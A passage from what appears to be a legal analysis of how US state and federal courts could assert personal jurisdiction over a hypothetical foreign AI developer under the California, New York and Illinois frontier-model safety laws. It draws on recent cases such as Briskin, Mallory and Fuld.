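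Goldman (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, answers that every defendant is subject to personal jurisdiction in at least one state. That is a fair answer for an American company, but not for Farland, which is not at home in any state. Goldman's objection that the rule is uncertain is stronger. On the broadest reading, a website operator could face suit in California for placing a cookie on a resident's device, even if the operator did not know where the resident was. Goldman could not think of a way for Shopify to avoid the ruling without changing its business.

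Judge Consuelo Callahan, dissenting in Briskin, called the majority's rule a "traveling cookie rule" because jurisdiction would follow the user. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a group of states supported Briskin, saying they needed to be able to enforce their consumer laws against companies that use local markets through the internet. An AI regulator would make the same argument and could also cite Judge Daniel Collins's concurrence. Collins reasoned that when a state specifically regulates how electronic systems handle transactions within its borders, the relevant conduct is the system's intended operation there. A law about AI services offered to residents would fit that description well, although Collins's opinion was not the court's.

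*Briskin* involved state-law claims and contacts with one state, so it is a better precedent for Farland's state than the MiniMax ruling. But it binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, and state courts can disagree with it. An older case involved VNG, a Vietnamese company that offered music through an app users had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. When a California music company sued VNG for copyright infringement, the trial judge found no specific jurisdiction in California. IP Update's *Jurisdiction Affirmed* reports that the Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2022 by counting VNG's contacts with the whole country under Rule 4(k)(2). A state enforcing its own law cannot use that rule to count nationwide contacts.

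Foreign companies still win some of these disputes, even in the Ninth Circuit. In December 2025, a federal court in Arizona dismissed an injury suit against a Chinese maker of electric vehicles, and a federal court in Idaho later did the same. Reed Smith, the law firm that represented the company, says the plaintiffs relied on its website, its lists of dealers and the activities of independent distributors. The website was passive, meaning it gave information but did not do business with customers. The courts looked at the company's contacts at the time of the events behind the suits, and some of the evidence came from after the injuries.

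The U.S. Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), on which the Narwal companies relied. The manufacturer had no employees, property or advertising in New Jersey, and the few machines that reached the state had come through other sellers, so a New Jersey court could not hear a claim against it.

Farland could compare the app store that sells its service to an independent dealer. The comparison is somewhat persuasive if only the store sets the terms and knows where customers live. It is weaker if Farland runs the service after the sale, because Farland's computers would then answer the subscriber's questions every day, while a car maker may never deal with the person who buys from a distributor. The state would still need to prove that Farland knew, or at least intended, that its users would include state residents.

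### Three penalty claims against Farland

Suppose the state's law requires a safety framework for each model, and Farland has not published any. Whether the state can sue over a particular model depends on what Farland did with that model.

If the state's law applies to training within its borders, the state has a good case for jurisdiction over a claim about the model trained on the 500 chips. Farland chose the hall, trained the model there and broke the law by doing so without a framework. The claim therefore arises out of the contact, and the state does not need to rely on the looser "relate to" half of the test.

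Farland would probably dispute the facts. If it had trained the model on 20,000 chips around the world, the 500 in the state would be 2.5 percent of the total. The state could reply that the law covers any training there, but a judge might doubt the connection if those chips had only run a few tests. If Farland had finished the training abroad before it brought the chips into the state, their later presence would not help the state's case. But if the chips had been used for training in the state, Farland could not undo that contact by moving them out afterward, as it might to avoid a forfeiture.

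The wording of the law could matter as much as the location of the chips. If the law applies only to developers that offer models to residents, the place of training is not part of the violation. The state could still argue that training in the state relates to the claim, because the framework should have described how Farland tested the model trained there, but its case would be weaker.

If Farland sold its model to residents, the state would argue that Farland served a market in the state and broke a rule about what it sold there. *Ford* supports this argument, but Gullett and Bandemer were injured residents, and the state may be unable to name anyone hurt by the missing document. *International Shoe* helps to fill that gap because Washington's claim did not depend on an injured resident either.

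The $6 million from the app store is weak evidence of sales to residents, because the store is based in the state and would owe Farland the same sum if every subscriber lived elsewhere. The state would need records of where subscribers were. If 5 percent of the money came from residents, the relevant sales would be worth $300,000. That could easily be enough for jurisdiction if it came from steady business, but a handful of accidental sign-ups probably would not be. In a court that follows *Briskin*, Farland could not avoid jurisdiction by showing that it treated residents the same as everyone else. In other courts, it might persuade a judge to require some effort aimed at the state, such as local advertising.

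Suppose that Farland trained this model at home, offers it only to customers in its own country, and uses the chips in the state to run its payroll. All the assets are still in the state or connected with it, and Farland acquired them deliberately, but none of them has anything to do with this model. Property is therefore the state's only basis for asserting jurisdiction, even if the state calls the chips and the cloud balance "contacts."

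The state might argue that Farland sells a different model to residents. That argument is hard to make after *Bristol-Myers*, where even sales of the same drug in California did not support claims by people who had bought and taken it elsewhere. It would be stronger if the law required a single framework for the whole company, because the missing document would then also relate to the model residents use. But the state would be relying on its sales claim and would have to prove those sales.

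The state also could not rely only on the danger that the model might pose to its residents. If a customer abroad used the model to attack a hospital in the state, *Walden* would still apply, and under *Walden* an injury suffered in a state does not by itself create a contact between the defendant and that state. The state would need evidence that Farland had aimed the attack there or taken some other deliberate step towards the state, and the payroll chips would not provide that evidence.

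## What can a state write into an AI law to reach foreign developers?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. The laws impose similar duties but differ in how closely they tie a violation to the developer's conduct in the state, which affects how easily each state could sue Farland.

### Three laws with the same thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same thresholds in its amended form,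 the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has them too. None of the three limits the revenue test to American sales, so a foreign developer could qualify on what it earns at home, and we assume that Farland does.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
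|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework duty starts in 2028 |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | None stated, except for the filing duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
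| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years; $1,000 a day for not filing | Every year; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial-services office for filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for filings |

An earlier version of New York's law covered more models. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, described it as also applying to knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model to train a smaller one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out. A foreign developer that distilled an American model, and stayed below 10²⁶ operations itself, would fall outside all three laws.

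Only Illinois requires annual independent audits, which will start in January 2028 at the earliest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could see unredacted records that a state would struggle to obtain from abroad. But the developer hires the auditor, so the requirement is of little use against a developer that ignores the law.

Farland's $10 million penalty looks high given the statutory caps. Reaching it would take ten violations at the maximum penalty in California, or four in New York or Illinois, one at $1 million and three at $3 million. A missing framework appears to be one violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million. Farland's cloud balance would cover that four times over if a court had jurisdiction to award it.

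### How the territorial wording affects jurisdiction

New York's clause covers models developed "in part" in the state, which matters because Farland has only 500 chips there. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the 500 chips would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so Farland could not have trained a frontier model on them alone. But if Farland used them for some of the training, or for fine-tuning afterwards, it developed the model partly in New York. The state would have to prove what Farland did there to show that the law applied, and the same evidence would help establish jurisdiction.

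The two questions can still have different answers. A model that runs on a server in New York is "operating" there, even if the cloud provider chose the server. But if the provider chose it, the server's location might not count as Farland's own contact with the state.

New York's filing duty fits the constitutional test better. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so a developer violates it by acting there. Illinois used nearly the same wording for its own filing duty but did not add a general territorial clause for the rest of its law.

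California's SB 53 does not require any act in California for the law to apply. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. Other legislatures may copy that blueprint, but this does not make SB 53 binding on developers everywhere, and California's courts would probably not read it so broadly. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), an overtime pay case, the California Supreme Court presumed that the legislature does not mean to regulate events outside the state unless it makes that intention clear. Buxbaum, who discusses this kind of presumption in disputes between states and between countries, links it partly to the Commerce Clause and federalism.

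A court would therefore probably require some connection between Farland's model and California, but the statute does not specify whether having users there, training there or something else would be enough. This omission does not make it easier for the attorney general to establish personal jurisdiction.

### What the three laws leave out

None of the three laws provides for serving court papers on a developer abroad. They also don't require a developer to appoint a local agent or accept the jurisdiction of the state's courts, or authorise the state to attach assets. SB 53 mentions service only for cases in which a whistleblower asks a court for an injunction against an employer.

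The contact details that developers must supply do not give the state a reliable way to serve a summons. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must name three contacts to receive "inquiries" from government bodies. A summons is not an inquiry, so Farland could object if the attorney general sent one to a named employee and treated that as proper service.

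General state law supplies some of what is missing. California's long-arm statute lets its courts hear any case that the Constitution allows. New York's statute covers only listed acts, such as doing business in the state, so Alibaba's first attempt to sue the makers of Alibabacoin there failed. A jurisdiction clause in the AI law would therefore add more in New York than in California. If a plaintiff seeks money, New York's procedural code already lets a court attach the property of a foreign corporation that is not qualified to do business in the state. *Shaffer* does not prevent New York courts from attaching property as security once they have jurisdiction over the company itself.

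### Consent by registration

A company can also agree to a court's jurisdiction, and states have long tried to make that agreement a condition of doing business. Robert Mallory worked as a freight-car mechanic for the Norfolk Southern railway in Ohio and Virginia, and later developed cancer, which he blamed on asbestos and other chemicals at work. He lived in Virginia, where the railway was based, but sued in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania requires companies from elsewhere to register before doing business there, and its statute lets its courts hear any claim against a company that has registered. Norfolk Southern had registered in 1998 and ran more than 2,000 miles of track in the state.

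Five justices held that this did not violate due process. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied on a 1917 decision that upheld a similar arrangement in Missouri. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the four dissenters, who thought Pennsylvania was evading the limits on general jurisdiction by calling its demand consent.

Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023) but joined only part of Gorsuch's opinion. He framed the question as one about a "large out-of-state corporation with substantial operations" in the state. According to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Rejects Due Process Clause Challenge to Pennsylvania Statute* (2023), his opinion is controlling because it is the narrowest. Alito relied on the railway's extensive operations in Pennsylvania, its frequent use of the state's courts and the clear notice it had received.

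Alito also thought there was a good chance that Pennsylvania had violated the Commerce Clause, because he could see no legitimate local interest in a dispute between outsiders about events elsewhere. The clause gives Congress power over interstate and foreign trade, and courts have long read it as limiting what states may do to that trade even when Congress has not acted. The Court did not decide whether Pennsylvania had exceeded that limit. Mondaq's *A Commerce Clause Follow-Up Regarding SCOTUS's Mallory Personal Jurisdiction Decision* counts Alito and the four dissenters as five justices who believed such statutes unconstitutional, though for different reasons. That slightly overstates Alito's position, since he left the question for the Pennsylvania courts.

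No other justice joined him on this point. The legal blog Conflict of Laws calls that unsurprising, because Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas had recently rejected as unworkable the kind of balancing the argument requires, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor was unlikely to accept the argument's rather vague account of the burden on small companies.

In July 2026, the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Consent-By-Registration Needs Due Process Guardrails* supported two requests for the U.S. Supreme Court to decide questions that *Mallory* had left open. Norfolk Southern wanted a ruling on the Commerce Clause. Samsung was challenging a decision from Georgia, whose registration statute, unlike Pennsylvania's, does not tell companies that registering means consenting to jurisdiction.

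### Could New York's filing become consent?

Farland would have to file a disclosure statement if it ran or offered its model in New York after January 1, 2027. As the law stands, filing one would not mean agreeing to be sued there. After *Mallory*, the legislature could add a sentence making every filer appoint a state official to receive court papers and accept the jurisdiction of New York's courts.

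It would be safer for the legislature to require consent in the act itself than to leave this to the office that runs the filing system. The office may make rules to implement the act and decide what information a disclosure statement contains, but consent to a lawsuit is hardly information. A court might doubt that the power to design a form includes the power to demand consent on it. The Georgia dispute is another reason for express wording, since Samsung complained that it had first registered before the courts announced the consequences of registration.

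The legislature would also have to decide which lawsuits the consent covered. Pennsylvania's version covers all lawsuits, and a company in Farland's position could easily distinguish itself from Norfolk Southern because it has no employees in the state and has not regularly used the state's courts. If New York used such a clause to sue Farland over a model that the company had trained and offered only at home, Alito's question about local interest would be hard to answer.

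Consent limited to suits by the attorney general under the RAISE Act would be much easier to defend, because New York has a clear local interest in enforcing its own safety rules for models with a connection to the state. Many of these claims would pass the minimum-contacts test even without a consent clause. The clause would still save the state a year or two of argument about server logs and subscriber addresses, and it would settle where to deliver the summons.

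### A developer that does not register

A foreign developer could choose not to file. The fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, so it would take more than 27 years to reach $10 million. The office can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, and Farland could contest the office's power over it as it would contest a court's.

The legislature might then declare that running a model in New York without filing counts as consent. In *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar Massachusetts law, which treated driving on the state's roads as appointing a local official to receive papers in suits over accidents. In *International Shoe*, the Court later made clear that such consent was a fiction and that the defendant's acts in the state justified jurisdiction. Such a clause would still give the state a convenient way to serve Farland. It would not give New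 York jurisdiction over a developer whose contacts with the state were otherwise too weak, because a company that never registered has not actually consented.

New York's insurance law goes further. It treats an unlicensed insurer from outside New York that does certain business in the state as having appointed the superintendent of financial services to receive court papers. If sued, the insurer must generally post security for the judgment or obtain a licence before it can file a defence. The superintendent's department also houses the new AI office.

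An AI law could borrow the idea but require the security at registration. A $1 million bond would cover the maximum penalty for a first violation. The state would not have to search for a cloud balance, and the developer would know what the money was for when it posted the bond. A developer that wanted New York customers might well accept this. A developer whose only presence in the state was a rack of chips could more easily move the chips to New Jersey than post a bond.

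### Can a state penalise what happens abroad?

Even with Farland's consent, a New York court could not apply New York law to everything Farland does. The Volokh Conspiracy, another legal blog, starts from a presumption that states control what happens within their own borders, especially when they are protecting residents from harm. Farland would write its framework and run most of its tests at home, so it could argue that a New York penalty regulates its conduct there.

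The Commerce Clause is now a weaker basis for that argument than it once seemed. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very tight confinement. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also lost on a separate test, which weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on interstate trade, but the justices disagreed about why.

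If California can set conditions for selling pork that farmers raise elsewhere, a state can probably set conditions for offering its residents a model that Farland trains abroad. The Court distinguished an older case about a law that directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state. A law that penalized Farland for a model it offers only in its home country would look more like the law in that case.

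Schmitt (2026), in *Rethinking the Scope of State Power*, reads *Pork Producers* as ending the Commerce Clause rule against extraterritorial laws, but argues that constitutional history and structure support a different limit. Under that limit, a state may not regulate local conduct "solely as an excuse" to control behaviour in other states. A rule about models that residents use should pass, because the state is protecting its own people. But a state might instead bar Farland from renting any local server, even for payroll, until Farland published a framework for a model with no users or compute in the state. The server would then be an excuse, much as the Greyhound shares were.

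Other clauses of the Constitution may also impose limits, but it is unclear exactly which ones do. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* lists several that courts have relied on in some periods and largely forgotten in others, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause.

Due process sets a firmer limit on when a state can apply its own law. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), a Texas man filed a claim on a tugboat's fire insurance policy from a Mexican company. He missed the policy's one-year deadline to sue, but a Texas statute made such short deadlines void. The Mexican company never appeared, so he garnished what two American reinsurers owed it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas could not apply its statute, even though it held the company's assets, because nothing about the policy had happened or was due to happen in Texas. The modern test, from *Allstate Insurance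 Co. v. Hague* (1981), requires significant contacts that give the state an interest in applying its law.

The state should base any penalty on what Farland did with residents or with local chips, not on its worldwide revenue or the number of its users abroad. A state generally may not punish a company for what it lawfully did elsewhere. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a Utah jury's $145 million award of punitive damages that rested largely on an insurer's conduct outside the state. Although the case did not involve a civil penalty, Farland could make the same argument against one.

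A sentence in *Fuld* could be read as a much stricter limit. While explaining why federal courts have more freedom than state courts to hear cases against foreign defendants, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that the Constitution gives the federal government, "and it alone," both nationwide and extraterritorial authority. Taken literally, that would prevent New York from attaching any legal consequence to what Farland does at home, but a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog calls the statement "demonstrably wrong."

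The blog is right if the sentence means that states can never regulate conduct beyond their borders. But in *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Court let Florida punish one of its citizens for collecting sponges with banned equipment, even if he had been outside the state's waters. Farland is not a citizen of any American state, but Holmes's 1911 opinion covers outsiders who cause harm within a state. The Court also did not need the remark to decide *Fuld*, which concerned the power of federal courts. It would be odd for the Court to overrule those decisions in passing, only two years after it let California regulate pork from other states' farms. Farland's lawyers will still quote the sentence, and some judges may accept their argument.

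### Foreign policy and federal preemption

The federal government can also displace a state law, and it has more ways to do so when the company is foreign. California required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. Meanwhile, the president agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that California could not enforce its law because the law interfered with that approach.

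Like the AI laws, that statute required companies to publish information, some of it about foreign affiliates. The AI laws are less vulnerable to challenge because they treat American and foreign developers alike and concern models that people use now. They would face a similar challenge if the president reached an agreement with Farland's home country about how to supervise its developers. A state law that singled out developers from one country would be even more vulnerable. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had imposed its own sanctions.

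In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also asked officials to draft a proposal for Congress to override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, as can a federal agency acting under powers Congress gave it. To win on the interstate commerce ground, the task force would have to overcome *Pork Producers*. MultiState suggests that New York's territorial clause could help protect the RAISE Act from a Commerce Clause challenge. California's law has no such clause.

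States kept enacting AI laws despite the order. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the amended version on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed in July, and at the signing Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling," according to Capitol News Illinois.

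The states left room for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. All three laws also let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one. In Illinois, that standard must include comparable independent audits.

If Congress completely overrode the state laws, a state attorney general would have no rule left to enforce, so Farland's chips and cloud balance would be of no use. A federal regulator that took over enforcement would sue in federal court, where Farland's contacts with the whole country could count toward jurisdiction.

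## Does the same limit bind the federal government?

In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* that the Fifth Amendment does not impose on federal courts the same minimum-contacts test that the Fourteenth Amendment imposes on state courts. At least seven federal appeals courts had held that it did, according to *US Supreme Court Opens the Door to More Flexible Personal Jurisdiction Test*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block. A federal AI regulator would therefore have more freedom to sue Farland than a state attorney general has, though the Court did not say how much more.

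### A statute with two named defendants

In 2004, Americans injured in attacks in Israel, and relatives of others who died, sued the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Palestinian Authority in New York. They relied on the Antiterrorism Act, a federal law that lets American victims of international terrorism claim triple damages. A jury awarded them $218.5 million in 2015, which the law tripled to $655.5 million. In 2016 the Second Circuit threw out the award for lack of personal jurisdiction because the attacks had no connection with the United States and were not aimed at it.

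Congress responded with the Promoting Security and Justice for Victims of Terrorism Act of 2019. The Act names the PLO and the Palestinian Authority and treats them as having consented to Antiterrorism Act suits if they do either of two things after a set date. The first is paying terrorists imprisoned for harming Americans, or the families of terrorists who died doing so. The second is keeping an office or other premises in the United States, or carrying out any activity there, apart from work connected with the United Nations. The family of Ari Fuld, an American stabbed in the West Bank in 2018, sued under the Act. The Second Circuit held it unconstitutional because neither kind of conduct would satisfy the minimum-contacts test.

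All nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for seven of them, in an opinion available on FindLaw. He reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment test protects defendants from unfair suits and keeps each state from intruding on the others. The second purpose can decide a case by itself, so a state's courts may lack jurisdiction even over a defendant who would suffer no inconvenience. But the federal government has no equals inside the country to intrude on, and its authority extends abroad. The Fifth Amendment therefore permits "a more flexible jurisdictional inquiry."

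Roberts then explained why this statute was valid, whatever the outer limit might be. It tied jurisdiction to conduct closely related to the United States. It reflected a judgment about terrorism and foreign policy by Congress and the president, and courts defer to such judgments. It covered only one narrow class of claims and two defendants, who knew in advance what would expose them to suit.

He did not decide whether a federal suit must also be reasonable, or whether the two organisations had validly consented. He thought the statute would easily meet any reasonableness requirement, since the defendants had billion-dollar budgets and had been litigating such cases in American courts for decades. The federal government had itself asked the Court not to hold that federal power was unlimited, partly because other countries might retaliate with broad claims of jurisdiction over Americans.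 American AI companies would be obvious targets for such claims because they do business almost everywhere.

Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit on federal jurisdiction. Early American judges took their limits from international law, which Congress could override if it did so clearly. Thomas relied on *Toland v. Sprague* (1838), in which Toland had attached property in Pennsylvania that belonged to Sprague, who lived in Gibraltar. The Court held that federal law did not let a plaintiff use attachment to reach someone beyond the court's process, but it accepted that Congress could provide otherwise. On this view, Congress could expressly make Farland's cloud balance a sufficient basis for jurisdiction. Only Justice Gorsuch joined that part of Thomas's opinion.

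### Three routes into federal court

A federal court needs both constitutional permission and a statute or procedural rule that authorises the summons. In *Rodriguez v. Imperial Brands, PLC*, Judge Newsom (2026) sets out the main ways Rule 4(k) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provides that authorisation.

| Rule | When it applies | Constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4(k)(1)(A) | A court of the state where the federal court sits could hear the case | Fourteenth Amendment |
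| 4(k)(1)(C) | A federal statute authorises service | Fifth Amendment |
| 4(k)(2) | The claim arises under federal law, and no state's courts could reach the defendant | Fifth Amendment |

In federal court, a claim under a state AI law usually has to rely on Rule 4(k)(1)(A), which applies the same limits on jurisdiction that bind the local state courts, so Farland's state would gain nothing by bringing its penalty claim there. A federal court could rarely hear the claim anyway, because the federal courts' power to hear state-law disputes between citizens of different places does not cover suits brought by a state.

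In *Akhmetshin v. Browder*, Judge Walker (2026) applied this rule even to the local courts of the District of Columbia, which the Fifth Amendment governs because the District is not a state. Rinat Akhmetshin, a lobbyist who lives in the District, sued William Browder, a British financier, for defamation under the District's local law. Browder had called him a "current spy operator in Washington" in a television interview in New York. Akhmetshin argued that *Fuld* should apply to the District's courts because they are governed by the Fifth Amendment. Judge Walker disagreed because he read *Fuld* as depending on which government's power a court exercises, and the District's local courts exercise only local power. They must therefore find minimum contacts, and one remark in an interview about a meeting in New York did not create them.

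The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Fuld Does Not Apply to District of Columbia* accepts the result but finds the reasoning hard to reconcile with *Fuld*, which repeatedly contrasted the two amendments as well as the two kinds of government. The post suggests instead that both amendments require connection and reasonableness, and that courts have added stricter rules for states because they coexist with other states. On either account, a court applying state law still uses the stricter test.

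The U.S. Supreme Court applied the ordinary state limits to foreign manufacturers in *Asahi* and *J. McIntyre*, and nothing in *Fuld* loosened them. Farland's state might argue that if the strict rules exist to protect other states, they have less purpose when the defendant is not at home in any state. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Legislative Control of Personal Jurisdiction* makes this argument, which is a good one for changing the law, and adds that victims of a foreign company may otherwise have no American court in which to sue.

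### Seizing assets under Rule 4(n)

Rule 4(n)(2), part of the same rule, lets a federal court assert jurisdiction over a defendant's assets in its district if the plaintiff shows that reasonable efforts to serve a summons there cannot produce personal jurisdiction. The court does so by seizing the assets in the way state law allows. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 expected courts to use this power rarely, for example against a fugitive or when assets were about to disappear. It also wrote that contacts insufficient to support a suit against the owner could not justify seizing the owner's property.

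Rule 4(n) would probably not help a federal regulator reach Farland's 500 chips or its cloud balance. Farland has a known address, so if Rule 4(k)(2) lets the regulator sue it directly, the regulator cannot show that personal jurisdiction is unobtainable. If Rule 4(k)(2) fails because a suit against Farland would be unreasonable, seizing its chips to decide the same claim would probably be unreasonable too. Rule 4(n) would be most useful if Farland had enough connection with the country to make a suit fair but was evading service.

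The committee wrote when courts assumed that the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments imposed the same test, so its warning about slight contacts may no longer hold for federal claims. But a procedural rule can only supply a method of seizure, and the Fifth Amendment still determines whether the seizure is valid.

### Is reasonableness enough of a limit?

*Rodriguez* was one of the first appeals to test what remains of that amendment's protection after *Fuld*. The Cuban government confiscated a family's cigarette factory in Havana in 1961. The heirs, who are American, sued under the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 federal law that makes anyone who "traffics" in such property liable to its American owners. One defendant, the British tobacco company Imperial Brands, had indirectly owned half of the Cuban company that used the factory. Another, the British advertising group WPP, had American subsidiaries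 that allegedly helped market the cigars.

Newsom held in July 2026 that the Helms-Burton Act did not authorise jurisdiction over these companies, because Congress had never said that it did. The heirs had cited a finding in the Act about the government's duty to protect Americans from confiscation, but a finding does not grant jurisdiction. The remaining possible basis was Rule 4(k)(2), which requires only that jurisdiction be consistent with the Constitution and federal law. After *Fuld*, the Constitution does not require minimum contacts for jurisdiction in federal court. The heirs had conceded that the suit must still be reasonable, and Newsom thought *Fuld* strongly suggested the same. He dismissed the case because the suit was not reasonable.

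He weighed the three factors Roberts had used. The heirs had a strong interest, since they could bring their claims nowhere else. The United States had a weaker interest than in *Fuld*, because the Act covers people whose conduct may have little to do with the country. The burden on the companies was "severe" because they would have to defend themselves across an ocean, and British law forbids British companies even to defend such suits without their government's permission. The companies also lacked clear notice, and neither had itself done anything in the United States meaningfully related to the claims.

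In *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026), William Dodge agrees that the companies should have won but thinks the reasoning is dangerous. He argues that Congress wrote its older statutes expecting the minimum-contacts test to apply. *Fuld* allowed Congress and the president to depart from that test when they made a considered judgment to do so, but Rule 4(k)(2), which the courts adopted to fill a small gap, reflects no such judgment. Newsom's reading would turn the rule into a "superhighway" for federal claims against foreign companies, including antitrust claims. Dodge would keep minimum contacts with the United States as the default until Congress addresses jurisdiction expressly. He also finds reasonableness too easy to manipulate, and notes that every foreign company bears the burden of crossing an ocean.

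*Further Thoughts on Personal Jurisdiction for Helms-Burton Act Claims*, also on the Transnational Litigation Blog, gives the best reply. *Fuld* held that the Fifth Amendment itself does not require minimum contacts, and Rule 4(k)(2) extends as far as the Constitution allows, so a judge could hardly read that requirement back into a rule that never mentioned it. Congress's silence still matters, because without an express statute it will usually be unreasonable to sue a defendant that has no related contacts with the country. The post also calls the historical evidence for Thomas's theory of unlimited power shaky.

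The reply follows the rule's wording more closely, but Dodge's approach would be easier for a company to plan around. Farland cannot easily predict how a judge will weigh the national interest in an AI law against the cost of defending a suit abroad. When Congress has been silent and the defendant has done nothing relevant in the country, though, the two approaches mostly give the same result.

### Two hotels in California

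A second appeals court avoided the disagreement and still rejected a suit against a company with valuable American property. Goce Gligorov, a Slovenian businessman, said Brunei's government had hired him to investigate corruption, then refused to pay him and conspired to ruin his reputation. He sued Brunei, several officials and three companies under a federal racketeering law. One of the companies, the Dorchester Group, owned the Bel Air Hotel and the Beverly Hills Hotel, where Gligorov alleged some of the plotting took place.

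In *Gligorov v. Nation of Brunei*, Judge Millett (2026) called Rule 4(k)(2) an "odd fit" for *Fuld* because judges, not Congress, wrote the rule. She did not need to decide whether *Fuld* applied, since both sides accepted a reasonableness test. Gligorov failed that test because he was a foreigner complaining of harm to his foreign business, and the United States had no evident interest in the dispute. Owning two hotels in the United States also did not give the Dorchester Group notice that it might be sued there over an overseas smear campaign against a man who, as far as the complaint showed, had never visited either hotel.

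The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases* points out that *Fuld* gave statutes authorising jurisdiction only as an example of when the difference between the amendments matters, so the difference could also matter under Rule 4(k)(2). The post adds that many claims like Gligorov's would fail even if the court had jurisdiction, because courts presume that federal statutes do not apply to conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so.

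Two luxury hotels are a far more substantial presence than 500 chips. If the hotels could not support jurisdiction over a claim unrelated to running them, a cloud balance will not support jurisdiction over a claim about a model that Farland trained and offered only at home.

### When assets do count

Assets mattered more in a dispute over two Indian satellites. In 2005 Antrix, a company owned by the Indian government, agreed to build and launch the satellites and lease radio spectrum to Devas, an Indian company. Antrix cancelled the deal in 2011, and arbitrators awarded Devas $562.5 million. Devas then asked a federal court in Washington State to confirm the award, which would turn it into a judgment Devas could collect.

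The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act governs suits against foreign governments and companies they own. In *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that personal jurisdiction exists under the Act "when an immunity exception applies and service is proper," as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Additional “Minimum Contacts” Requirement For Personal Jurisdiction* (2025) reports. The Ninth Circuit had added a minimum-contacts requirement that the Act does not contain. The argument for that requirement was so weak that Antrix did not defend it before the Court, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Remands CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025). The decision came two weeks before *Fuld* and left open whether the Fifth Amendment requires minimum contacts, as the Constitutional Law Reporter (2025) notes.

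When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, Judge Koh (2026) held in August that jurisdiction was reasonable (*Devas Multimedia Private Ltd. v. Antrix Corp. Ltd*). She assumed that Antrix had Fifth Amendment rights. The United States had an interest in honouring its treaty on foreign arbitration awards, and Antrix had not complained of any hardship. Devas had a substantial interest because no foreign court could give it access to property Antrix might own in the United States.

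This is the most favourable treatment of American assets in the cases since *Fuld*, but it would help a regulator less than it seems to. Arbitrators had already decided that Antrix owed the money, whereas no one has yet decided that Farland owes anything. Antrix had also agreed to arbitrate and to let courts enter the result. Congress had expressly granted jurisdiction, but that grant does not cover private companies. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Forum Connections in Arbitration Enforcement* (2026) treats it as an open question whether *Fuld* helps creditors who pursue private debtors. Devas may still not collect, because Indian courts have set the award aside for fraud, as Steptoe's *Due Process Post-Fuld and Statute of Limitations for ICSID Cases* reports. The trial judge must now decide what effect that has.

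### What *Shaffer* still contributes

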